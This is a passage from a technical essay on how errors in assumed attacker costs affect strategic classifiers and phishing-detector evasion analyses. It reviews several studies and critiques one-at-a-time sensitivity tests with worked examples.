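An attacker with a budget of 12 can change a feature by 120 units if each unit costs 0.1. If an expert estimates the cost at 0.2, the classifier's developer prepares for a change of only 60 units. The same error of 0.1 hardly matters for a feature that costs 10 per unit, because the predicted change falls only from 1.20 to 1.19 units.

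The effect of an error in a feature's assigned cost also depends on the feature's weight in the classifier. The error is harmless if the classifier ignores the feature, but it can move many people across the threshold if the feature is easy to change and has a large weight.

Rating costs by category hides this kind of error. Almost half of the ratings in the Twitter schedule are "negligible", and an expert has little reason to ask whether a negligible change costs one cent or ten. For the same money, an attacker can make ten times as much of the change at one cent as at ten.

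Assuming low costs to be safe doesn't always work either. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on costs, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a deliberately cautious guess can fail. Both are right about the problems they study. A low estimate keeps attackers out, as the threshold of 13 kept out every unqualified applicant. But it fails when honest people also have to make changes to be accepted and the classifier requires changes that are too costly for them.

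For phishing, overestimating costs is the more relevant of the two dangers, since most website owners don't edit their sites to satisfy a phishing detector. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the phishing study's schedule, because it assumes that increasing a feature costs the same as decreasing it, which is wrong for domain age.

### Evidence that classifiers can tolerate wrong costs

In their review-spam experiment, Hardt and colleagues used 15 features and 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assigned costs at three levels: 1 for features that are somewhat costly to increase, −1 for features that are somewhat costly to decrease, and 0.1 for features that are cheap to increase. They call these values "rather arbitrary". The costs represent a spammer's lost income, so removing a web address from a spam review is costly even though it takes seconds.

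Hardt and colleagues then deliberately added random errors to the cost schedule used to train their classifier, while the simulated spammers responded to the original costs. They also added a term to the spammers' true costs, based on the squared distance between the old and new review, and left it out of the costs used for training. In one test, the angle between the assumed and true costs was about 23 degrees. For two features with equal true costs, that is like assuming one costs 2.5 times as much as the other. Even so, their classifier beat a standard one when spammers made only small changes.

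Random errors in the costs do relatively little harm, because an overestimate for one feature can offset an underestimate for another. But experts' errors may all be in the same direction, for example if they assume that everything to do with a domain is slow to change. Hardt and colleagues compared their classifier with one that ignores manipulation. Theirs did better, which shows that rough costs are better than none, but a classifier with accurate costs might still do much better.

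Mixing the standard classifier's weights into the assumed costs improved the results further, often giving a better balance between accuracy and resistance to manipulation. However, the costs then partly measure how well each feature identifies spam. As with the tuned ranges in the Twitter study, this can make a cost schedule more useful for training but less accurate as a description of attackers.

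In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) prove a guarantee that holds even if the errors aren't random. They replace costs with a graph that has an arrow from one version of an input to another if the change is worth its cost. A cost error matters only if it adds or removes an arrow. If an attacker's budget is 4, mistaking a cost of 3.9 for 3 changes nothing, but mistaking a cost of 4.1 for 3.9 adds an arrow.

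They count a loss whenever the classifier gets an input wrong, and also whenever it rejects an input that could get accepted by changing. The guarantee is

true loss ≤ ordinary error rate + share that could get accepted by changing, on the assumed map + d

where d measures how much the two maps differ. It is the largest share of inputs, for any classifier under consideration, on which the maps disagree about whether a rejected input could get accepted by changing. If the ordinary error rate is 3%, the assumed map shows that 5% of inputs could get accepted by changing, and d is 2%, then the true loss is at most 10%.

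This doesn't contradict the theorem of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, because d depends on how many inputs an error affects, not on the size of the error. In the loan example, if people can add 13 points instead of 10, every unqualified applicant can pass a threshold of 10. If 90% of applicants are unqualified, d is at least 90% and the guarantee is useless. But a tenfold error in the cost of an edit leaves d at zero if nobody can make that edit at either the estimated or the true cost.

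| Result | Errors in the assumed costs | Data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld | Any error at all | The worst possible for that error | Correct decisions after everyone has adjusted |
| Hardt and colleagues | Random | Real reviews | Accuracy compared with a standard classifier |
| Lechner and Urner | Any error that affects few inputs | Any | Correct decisions without anyone having to adjust |

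The last column matters too. The loan classifier with a threshold of 10 is perfect by the first measure if people can add 10 points. It fails for every qualified applicant by Lechner and Urner's measure, because all of them have to change their features to be accepted.

To use the guarantee, a defender needs some idea of d. Lechner and Urner show how to learn a map from examples, but each example has to list every change possible for one person or input. A bank might be able to collect some of this information from its customers, but phishers are unlikely to provide it.

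### Training against a range of possible costs

A defender who is unsure of the costs can train against all the plausible ones instead of choosing a single estimate. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, proposed starting from a reasonable estimate, adding a set of similar costs around it, and choosing the classifier that does best under the worst of them. If C is the set of plausible costs and f is a classifier, the aim is to find

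the f that minimizes [the largest error rate of f for any c in C]

In the loan example, suppose the lender knows only that applicants can add between 10 and 11.5 points. A threshold of 10 works if they add 10 but lets in the unqualified applicants if they add 11.5. A threshold of 10.8 works across that range, because unqualified applicants reach at most 10.5 and qualified ones reach at least 11.

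Searching every combination of costs would take far too long with many features, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld found a shortcut. For a given classifier, the costs matter only through a single number, the most they let anyone raise their score. Their algorithm finds the most damaging value of that number, adjusts the classifier to cope with it, and repeats. Apart from the error due to limited data, the guaranteed gap between the result and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

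Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's work is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the method would lose on real data. The method also has no guarantee if the true costs lie outside the set. They expect performance to decline gradually in that case but leave the proof to others.

Making the set of possibilities very wide doesn't solve the problem. If people might add anywhere from 10 to 13 points, no threshold works for every possibility. When only 10% of applicants are qualified, the threshold with the best worst-case result is above 12, and it rejects every qualified applicant if people add only 10 points.

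Independent ratings from several experts could provide a first version of the set, with the cost of each change ranging from the lowest estimate to the highest. The set would still miss the true cost if the experts all made the same mistake. When costs are low, even close agreement leaves a lot of uncertainty about how far an attacker can change a feature. If every expert puts a cost between 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, an attacker with a budget of 12 might be able to change the feature by 60 units or by 120. A defender who can measure only a few costs should therefore start with the lowest-cost edits to the features that the classifier relies on most.

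## Testing whether conclusions survive a different cost ordering

Many costs in an attack schedule are uncertain, so it matters which conclusions would change if the costs did. A sensitivity analysis checks this by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Allagan and colleagues ran several such tests and concluded that their main findings depend only on the cost ordering, in which surface edits cost the least and infrastructure edits the most. However, no test made surface edits cost more than infrastructure edits, and several could not have changed the median MEC for any classifier.

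### Four ways to change a cost schedule

The fake bank from the first section shows how the possible tests differ. Its score has to rise from −4 to 0. Raising an input by one step adds 1 point for links, 2 for the certificate and 3 for domain age.

| Test | Cost of one step (links, certificate, domain age) | Lowest-cost attack | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 1, 1, 4 | Links to +1, certificate to +1 | 3 |
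| Multiply every cost by 5 | 5, 5, 20 | Links to +1, certificate to +1 | 15 |
| Change a size but keep the order | 1, 1, 1.5 | Domain age to 0, plus one step of links or certificate | 2.5 |
| Move the certificate to the infrastructure group | 1, 4, 4 | Links to 0, domain age to 0 | 5 |
| Reverse the order | 4, 4, 1 | Domain age to +1 | 2 |

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number λ leaves the cheapest attack unchanged and only affects how much a fixed budget can buy:

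new S(B) = old S(B / λ)

If every cost in the phishing schedule doubled, an attacker with a budget of 4 could make only the changes that a budget of 2 allows now. The share of caught sites that GBDT still catches at a budget of 4 would rise from 2% to 22%. Scaling every cost by the same factor has the same effect as changing the budget, so it doesn't test the ordering.

Changing the sizes of the costs while keeping their order tests whether the ranking alone is enough to support the conclusion. The third row shows that it isn't for the fake bank. Moving one feature to another group tests a single judgement, such as whether getting a certificate takes only a day.

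Reversing the cost order tests whether the ranking affects which features attackers edit. If they still edit the same features when those cost the most, the classifier or the data must explain the choice. In the fake bank example, the attacker switches to domain age under the reversed order, so the attacker originally edited the links and the certificate because they cost less to change.

### When a ranking is enough to compare two attacks

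A cost ranking is always enough to tell which of two single edits costs less, but not always which of two sets of edits does. For example, m edits that cost 1 each cost less in total than one edit that costs k only if k is more than m, and a ranking doesn't give the value of k.

Some bundles can still be compared without knowing any sizes. Suppose attack A consists of the edits a₁ to aₘ, and each of them can be paired with a different edit in attack B that ranks at least as high. Call the partners b₁ to bₘ. Then

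C(B) − C(A) = [c(b₁) − c(a₁)] + … + [c(bₘ) − c(aₘ)] + cost of B's unpaired edits

No bracket is negative under the ranking, and the unpaired edits can't have a negative cost either. Attack A therefore never costs more than attack B, whatever numbers the schedule assigns. If B has an unpaired edit with a positive cost, or if any edit in A ranks strictly below its partner, A costs less.

Conversely, if A's edits cannot each be paired with a different edit in B of equal or higher rank, some costs consistent with the ranking make A cost more than B. Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff (2022) prove this in *Ordinal Optimization Through Multi-objective Reformulation* for any problem in which costs are ranked categories, such as choosing a cycle route by the safety of its streets. If there is no such pairing, there is some rank at or above which A has more edits than B. Suppose B has q of these edits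 and A has at least q + 1. If each of them costs about M and every lower-ranked edit costs about 1, then A costs at least about M(q + 1), while B costs at most about Mq plus the number of its remaining edits. A therefore costs more when M is large enough.

| Attack A | Attack B | Does the ranking decide? |
|---|---|---|
| One surface step | One infrastructure step | Yes, A costs less |
| Two surface steps | One semi-domain step and one infrastructure step | Yes, A costs less |
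| Two surface steps | One infrastructure step | No, A costs less only if the infrastructure step costs more than two surface steps |
| One surface step and one infrastructure step | Two semi-domain steps | No, it is 5 against 6 in the phishing schedule, but 7 against 6 if an infrastructure step costs 6 |

Economists use the same rule to compare bundles of goods. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2022), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules*, apply it to the players that sports teams pick, citing a 1979 paper by Brams and Straffin for the rule. *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026), a study of how to share things like tickets, gives an example like the last row of the table. If someone ranks four objects in the order a, b, c, d, the ranking doesn't determine whether a and d together are worth more than b and c together.

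The pairing rule settles part of the phishing result. Because surface edits rank lowest, only an attack with fewer edits can cost less than one made entirely of surface edits. So if one surface edit gets a site past the classifier, no other attack can cost less under any schedule with that ordering. With all 30 features, Allagan and colleagues found that 31% of caught sites could evade through a single edit costing 1. If a site needs two surface edits, only a single edit to a semi-domain or infrastructure feature could cost less, and whether it does depends on the sizes of the costs.

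Some rules for comparing ranked costs don't suit attacks. *Shortest Paths with Ordinal Weights* (Schäfer, Dietz and colleagues, 2018) compares evacuation routes by the quality of their streets. When one route has more segments than another, the rule compares only as many segments as the shorter one has, so two segments of a given quality count as no worse than one. That may be reasonable for an evacuation where distance is considered separately, but two edits take an attacker more work than one edit of the same kind.

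#### Adding a limit to the ranking

An analyst who can't estimate a cost exactly may still be sure that it exceeds some multiple of another cost. Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff Santos (2026), in *Adapting Polyhedral Dominance Cones to Ordinal Preference Structures*, add limits of this kind to a ranking. If cycle route segments are only ranked by safety, the comparison can't rule out a route that takes nine safe segments to avoid a single unsafe one, although most cyclists would reject that detour. Adding the limit that one unsafe segment is better than nine safe ones rules out the detour without assigning a number to either kind of segment.

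These limits multiply along the ranking. If two surface edits cost less than one semi-domain edit, and three semi-domain edits cost less than one infrastructure edit, then six surface edits cost less than one infrastructure edit.

The claim that a six-month wait is a bigger obstacle than ten quick page edits is easy to defend for a phisher who starts with a new domain. That claim is enough to rank any attack that needs at most ten such edits as easier than any attack that needs the wait. It also avoids the false precision of assigning the wait a cost of exactly 8.

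### What the phishing study tested

Allagan and colleagues report sensitivity results only for the base schedule and, unless they note otherwise, for GBDT with all 30 features. The table adds the costs each test implies and whether the test could have changed the median.

| Test | One step (surface, semi-domain, infrastructure) | Median MEC | Edits on the top three features | Could the median have changed? |
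|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base schedule | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 89% | |
| Surface costs × 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 87% | Yes |
| Surface costs × 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 6 | 84% | Yes |
| Surface costs × 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 8 | 82% | Yes |
| Semi-domain costs × 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 4 | 2 | 89% | Yes |
| Semi-domain costs × 2 | 1, 6, 4 | 2 | 89% | No |
| Infrastructure costs × 0.5 | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 88% | No |
| Infrastructure costs × 2 | 1, 3, 8 | 2 | 90% | No |
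| Certificate moved to semi-domain | 1, 3, 4, with certificate at 3 | 2 | 84% | Yes |
| The same move in the RA-8 feature set | 1, 3, 4, with certificate at 3 | 3 | 95% | Yes |
| Each cost × a random factor from 0.8 to 1.2, 50 times | 0.8–1.2, 2.4–3.6, 3.2–4.8 | 2 ± 0 | 88% ± 2 points | No, after rounding |

Some of these tests change the ordering. Doubling semi-domain costs or halving infrastructure costs makes semi-domain edits the most expensive group. Multiplying surface costs by 4 makes a surface step cost more than a semi-domain step and the same as an infrastructure step.

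Allagan and colleagues call the random test "rank-preserving", but it can change the ranking too. A semi-domain step can cost up to 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, while an infrastructure step can cost as little as 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If the factors are independent, a given pair of these steps changes order with probability 1/24, or in about two of the 50 draws.

None of the tests makes a surface edit cost more than an equal-sized edit to an infrastructure feature. The surface multipliers stop at 4, where the two costs are equal, and 5 would have been the first to reverse their order. The tests therefore don't directly check the claim that the results depend on the original ordering.

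#### Why some tests had to give a median of 2

In the base schedule, semi-domain edits cost at least 3 and infrastructure edits at least 4, so if a site has an MEC of 2 or less, its lowest-cost attack must use only surface edits. Doubling the cost of semi-domain or infrastructure edits doesn't change the cost of that attack and can't lower the cost of any other, so the median MEC stays at 2.

Halving infrastructure costs can't lower the median either, because the cheapest infrastructure edit then costs 2 and any attack that includes one must cost at least that much. Halving semi-domain costs could have lowered the median, because a semi-domain step then cost 1.5 and the median could have fallen to that level.

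The random test has a similar problem. If every cost changes by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so does every site's MEC. The old lowest-cost attack is still available and costs at most 1.2 times as much as before. Any other attack cost at least the old MEC, so it now costs at least 0.8 times that. The new median must be between

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 1.2 × 2 = 2.4

and every number in that range rounds to 2. With random factors on every cost, the median would almost never be exactly 2, so the reported "2 ± 0" must be rounded. The test does say something about concentration, because the random factors break ties between surface features, and the top three still received about 88% of the edits.

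A range of 20% either way is also much narrower than the errors in the schedule. It covers an infrastructure step that costs 3.2 instead of 4, but not a step like the DNS record, which belongs in the surface group.

#### Moving the certificate

Moving the certificate to the semi-domain group did not change the median with all 30 features, because the attacker could edit other surface features instead. In RA-8, where almost every attack began with the certificate, the median rose from 2 to 3.

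The rise is smaller than the increase in the cost of a certificate upgrade. A full upgrade from −1 to +1 went from 2 units to 6, so most sites that still evaded for 3 must have done so another way. Some needed only a single certificate step, which now costs 3. But GBDT's lower quartile in RA-8 was 2, so at most about a quarter of the sites could have evaded with a single step. For the median to be 3, at least another quarter must have had a different way to evade at that cost.

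Allagan and colleagues don't identify the other route. It may have been a single step on a semi-domain feature, such as moving the Google listing from −1 to 0. That feature never has the value 0 in the data, so the attack might be impossible for a real website. Repeating the test with only the values that occur in the data would show whether the median stops at 3.

The evidence on actual times also suggests that the DNS record and the length of registration should move to the surface group, and that the certificate may need an infinite cost for reaching +1 in the 2015 data. We can predict the direction of some of these effects without another search, because lowering a cost can never raise any site's MEC and raising a cost can never lower it. Correcting the DNS record and the length of registration can therefore only make evasion look easier, while correcting the certificate can only make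 it look harder.

The reported tests do not cover the strict schedule or the sites that could not evade under it. A useful test would remove the infinite costs one feature at a time, then in groups, and count how many of these sites could evade after each change.

### Low costs or a classifier's reliance

Attackers may edit links, certificate and form destination most because these features cost little to change or because the classifier relies on them. The test that multiplied surface costs by 4 comes closest to separating these explanations. In that test, cost gave the attacker no reason to prefer a surface step to an infrastructure step, and a semi-domain step cost less than either. The same three features were still edited most, with 82% of the edits.

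The median was 8. It could not have been higher, since the old attacks were still available at four times their old cost, but it could have been lower. For at least half the sites, nothing that cost less than 8 got past the classifier, including a full semi-domain upgrade, which cost 6, and a semi-domain step combined with an infrastructure step, which cost 7.

Multiplying the cost of the fake bank's surface edits by 4 makes every step cost 4, and every lowest-cost attack then includes domain age. Its attacker had been avoiding this influential feature because of its cost. GBDT's attackers, by contrast, mostly kept to the same features when those features no longer had a lower cost, which suggests that the classifier depends heavily on them.

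Allagan and colleagues' results support a more limited claim than their conclusion that robustness is "governed by feature economics rather than model complexity". Surface costs determine how much a typical attack costs, since the median rises from 2 to 8 as they increase. But which features the attacker edits seems to depend largely on what GBDT learned from this dataset.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the three leading features can take the value 0, so an attacker can sometimes raise them by a single step. A cleaner test would allow only values that occur in the data and assign the same cost to every change, whatever the feature. The features edited most often would then be those with the most influence on the classifier.

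There is weak independent evidence that classifiers rely on two of the three features. *Phishing Websites Detection* (2015), an analysis on a personal website, trained a random forest on similar features and ranked them by importance. The top feature, a hyphen in the domain name, was set to 100. On that scale, links scored 86, the certificate 85, traffic 64 and domain age 35. The form destination was not in the top ten.

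By that ranking, links and the certificate are both important and easy to change. The form destination is easy to change but less important. The hyphen is easy to change and very important, yet it is not among the three features that GBDT's attackers edited most. Neither ease of change nor importance alone predicts those three. A random forest and GBDT may also rely on different features, so the best comparison would use importance scores from the GBDT model that Allagan and colleagues attacked.

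Allagan and colleagues report results of the surface-cost test only for GBDT. They write that the model families remain similar under this kind of scaling, but they give no figures for the other three. Against a model that relies more on domain age or traffic, an attacker might switch to changing those features once surface edits cost as much.

### Why changing one cost at a time misses combinations

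An attacker can choose between routes, so raising the cost of one may have no effect until the others are expensive too. Suppose a site can evade the classifier by fixing its links, which costs 2 units, fixing its certificate, which also costs 2, or ageing its domain, which costs 8.

| Cost of links | Cost of certificate | MEC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 |

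Changing one cost at a time suggests that neither the links nor the certificate matters, but raising both costs together makes the attack four times as expensive. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing two things together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The result for the certificate with all 30 features looks like the third row of this table. Allagan and colleagues never moved the certificate and the links to a more expensive group together, so they may have missed a result like the one in the fourth row.

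Cost reductions can also interact. Suppose one attack requires changing both domain age and traffic, at 8 units each, and another attack costs 10 in total. Halving only one of the first attack's costs lowers its total from 16 to 12, so the attacker still chooses the second, but halving both lowers it to 8 and the attacker switches to the first.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show how much a test can miss when it changes one cost at a time. Three uncertain costs can be represented as the dimensions of a cube, with the best estimates at its center. Changing one cost at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three costs are extreme. The tested points all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube's volume.

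*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, an earlier paper, shows how few combinations of assumptions can be tested by changing one at a time. With ten uncertain costs, the combinations this method can reach all lie within a ten-dimensional sphere that fills only 0.25% of the cube containing every combination, so at least 99.75% go untested. The untested combinations don't necessarily give different answers. If the result is a plain weighted sum of the assumptions, changing one at a time is enough. But an MEC is the smallest of many sums, so it can change abruptly when the attacker switches routes.

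Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one factor at a time. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) had earlier put the share of faulty analyses at 96%, but that figure came from searching papers for keywords, while the later review involved reading them. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that researchers like the method partly because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the one factor that changed. Changing all the factors together may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of answers.

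A better test draws all the costs together from wide ranges, calculates the MEC each time, and then measures how much of the variation each cost explains. If Y is the MEC and Xᵢ is one of the costs, the share that Xᵢ explains by itself is

Sᵢ = Var(average of Y for each value of Xᵢ) / Var(Y)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example with two routes, suppose the links and the certificate each cost 2 or 20 with equal probability. The MEC is 8 in one case out of four and 2 otherwise, so its mean is 3.5 and its variance is 6.75. When the links cost 2, the average MEC is 2, and when they cost 20, it is 5. The variance of those two averages is 2.25, so the links explain 2.25 / 6.75, or one third, of the variation. The certificate explains another third, and the last third comes from their interaction.

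The random test by Allagan and colleagues changed all the costs together, but only by up to 20%. Their other tests covered wider ranges but changed one group or one feature at a time. Varying all the group costs together over a wide range would be feasible. Multiplying every cost by the same number changes nothing important, so the three group costs reduce to two ratios, semi-domain to surface and infrastructure to surface. Ten values of each ratio make 100 combinations. At 0.3 seconds per search, testing 300 sites would take 100 × 300 × 0.3 = 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours per model, though searches take longer when evasion needs more edits.

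The search's limit of 18 units should rise with the costs. If surface edits cost four times as much, the cost of an attack can rise from 5 units to 20, and the search no longer finds it. This affects few sites in the phishing study because only 2% of them survive a budget of 4 with GBDT, but it could distort a test with larger multipliers.

### A study that tried 144 cost settings

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tests its costs more thoroughly. It simulates four wells with 15 instruments. When a reading looks wrong, the software estimates the probability that the cause is a fault, the weather or an attack. The operator then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, such as sending a maintenance crew or alerting the security team. These costs are the operator's losses rather than the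 attacker's expenses, but they are also guesses. In the main schedule, ignoring an attack costs 60 units, alerting the security team when nothing is wrong costs 6, and asking an analyst to review a harmless case costs 3.

Aljumaily and colleagues recalculated the results for 144 combinations of four assumptions:

- the cost of missing an attack, from 20 to 600;
- the cost of a false alert to the security team, from 2 to 20;
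- the chance that an analyst's review resolves an attack, from 50% to 100%;
- the share of cases that are attacks, from 0.5% to 10%.

In each of the 144 combinations, the method with the lowest cost was one of the paper's own. Waiting six hours before deciding, with the option of asking an analyst, was best in 113. Deciding immediately with the same option was best in 21, and immediately choosing the lowest-cost action without an analyst was best in the other 10. The abstract states that a method that defers ambiguous cases was best in all 144, but the counts show this for only 134. An operator who had to choose one method in advance would have picked the best one in at most 78% of the combinations.

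The best method sometimes won by only a small margin. When a false alert cost 2 and a missed attack cost 60, it cost 0.61 per case, compared with 0.65 for sending every alarm to the security team. An operator might reasonably accept a difference that small in exchange for the simpler policy of sending every alarm.

Aljumaily and colleagues also report a break-even value, the point at which two options cost the same. Their model charges nothing for the six-hour wait, although an attack may do damage during that time. If waiting saves s units per case, lasts h hours, and a share p of cases are attacks, the break-even damage per hour is

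d = s / (p × h)

If all four causes, including normal operation, are equally common, waiting reduces the average cost from 3.18 to 2.56, a saving of 0.62. The break-even is 0.62 / (0.25 × 6), or about 0.41 units per hour. The reported range is 0.23 to 0.50, which is less than 1% of the cost of a missed attack. A fairly slow attack could therefore do enough damage to make deciding immediately better than waiting.

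The break-even is more useful than the count of 113 wins, because an operator can compare it with what an hour of a real attack would cost. All 144 combinations leave out the cost of waiting, so testing more combinations of the same four assumptions would not have exposed the problem. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they tested four numbers and not the structure of their cost table. They also chose the costs themselves, without asking operators.

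### Finding the cost at which a conclusion flips

An analyst can calculate a break-even value for an attack schedule in the same way. Suppose the cheapest attack that avoids a disputed feature costs a. Another attack moves that feature up by n steps at a price of k each, and its other edits cost b. The second attack is cheaper when b + nk is less than a, so the break-even price is

k = (a − b) / n

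One conclusion about the fake bank is that the attacker leaves domain age alone. Fixing the links and the certificate costs 3, so a = 3. Three attacks that change domain age are possible alternatives to this one.

| Competing attack | Cost of other edits (b) | Steps of domain age (n) | Break-even price per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to 0, domain age to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Certificate to +1, domain age to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
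| Domain age to +1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The conclusion flips at the highest break-even cost, 2. The schedule assigns 4, so the conclusion holds unless the true cost is less than half that estimate. If domain age can't take the value 0, as in the phishing data, only the last attack is possible. The attacker would then prefer it only if the full change from −1 to +1 cost less than 3 units, and the schedule assigns 8.

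The surface costs may also be wrong. If each surface step costs s and the value 0 is allowed, the attacker starts changing domain age when s + k < 3s, that is, when k < 2s.

| Price of a surface step (s) | Price of a domain-age step (k) | Links and certificate | One surface step and one domain-age step | Does the attacker change domain age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | No |
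| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.8 | No |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Yes |

The conclusion holds if surface costs are raised by half or if the cost of domain age is cut by 30%, but it changes if both are done together. Testing one cost at a time would have missed this, because the conclusion survives each error separately.

Every caught site has its own break-even price. With thousands of sites, an analyst could plot the share whose cheapest attack changes as k falls. If most change just below the assigned price, the conclusion depends on an accurate estimate, but if they change only at a tenth of that price, a rough estimate is enough.
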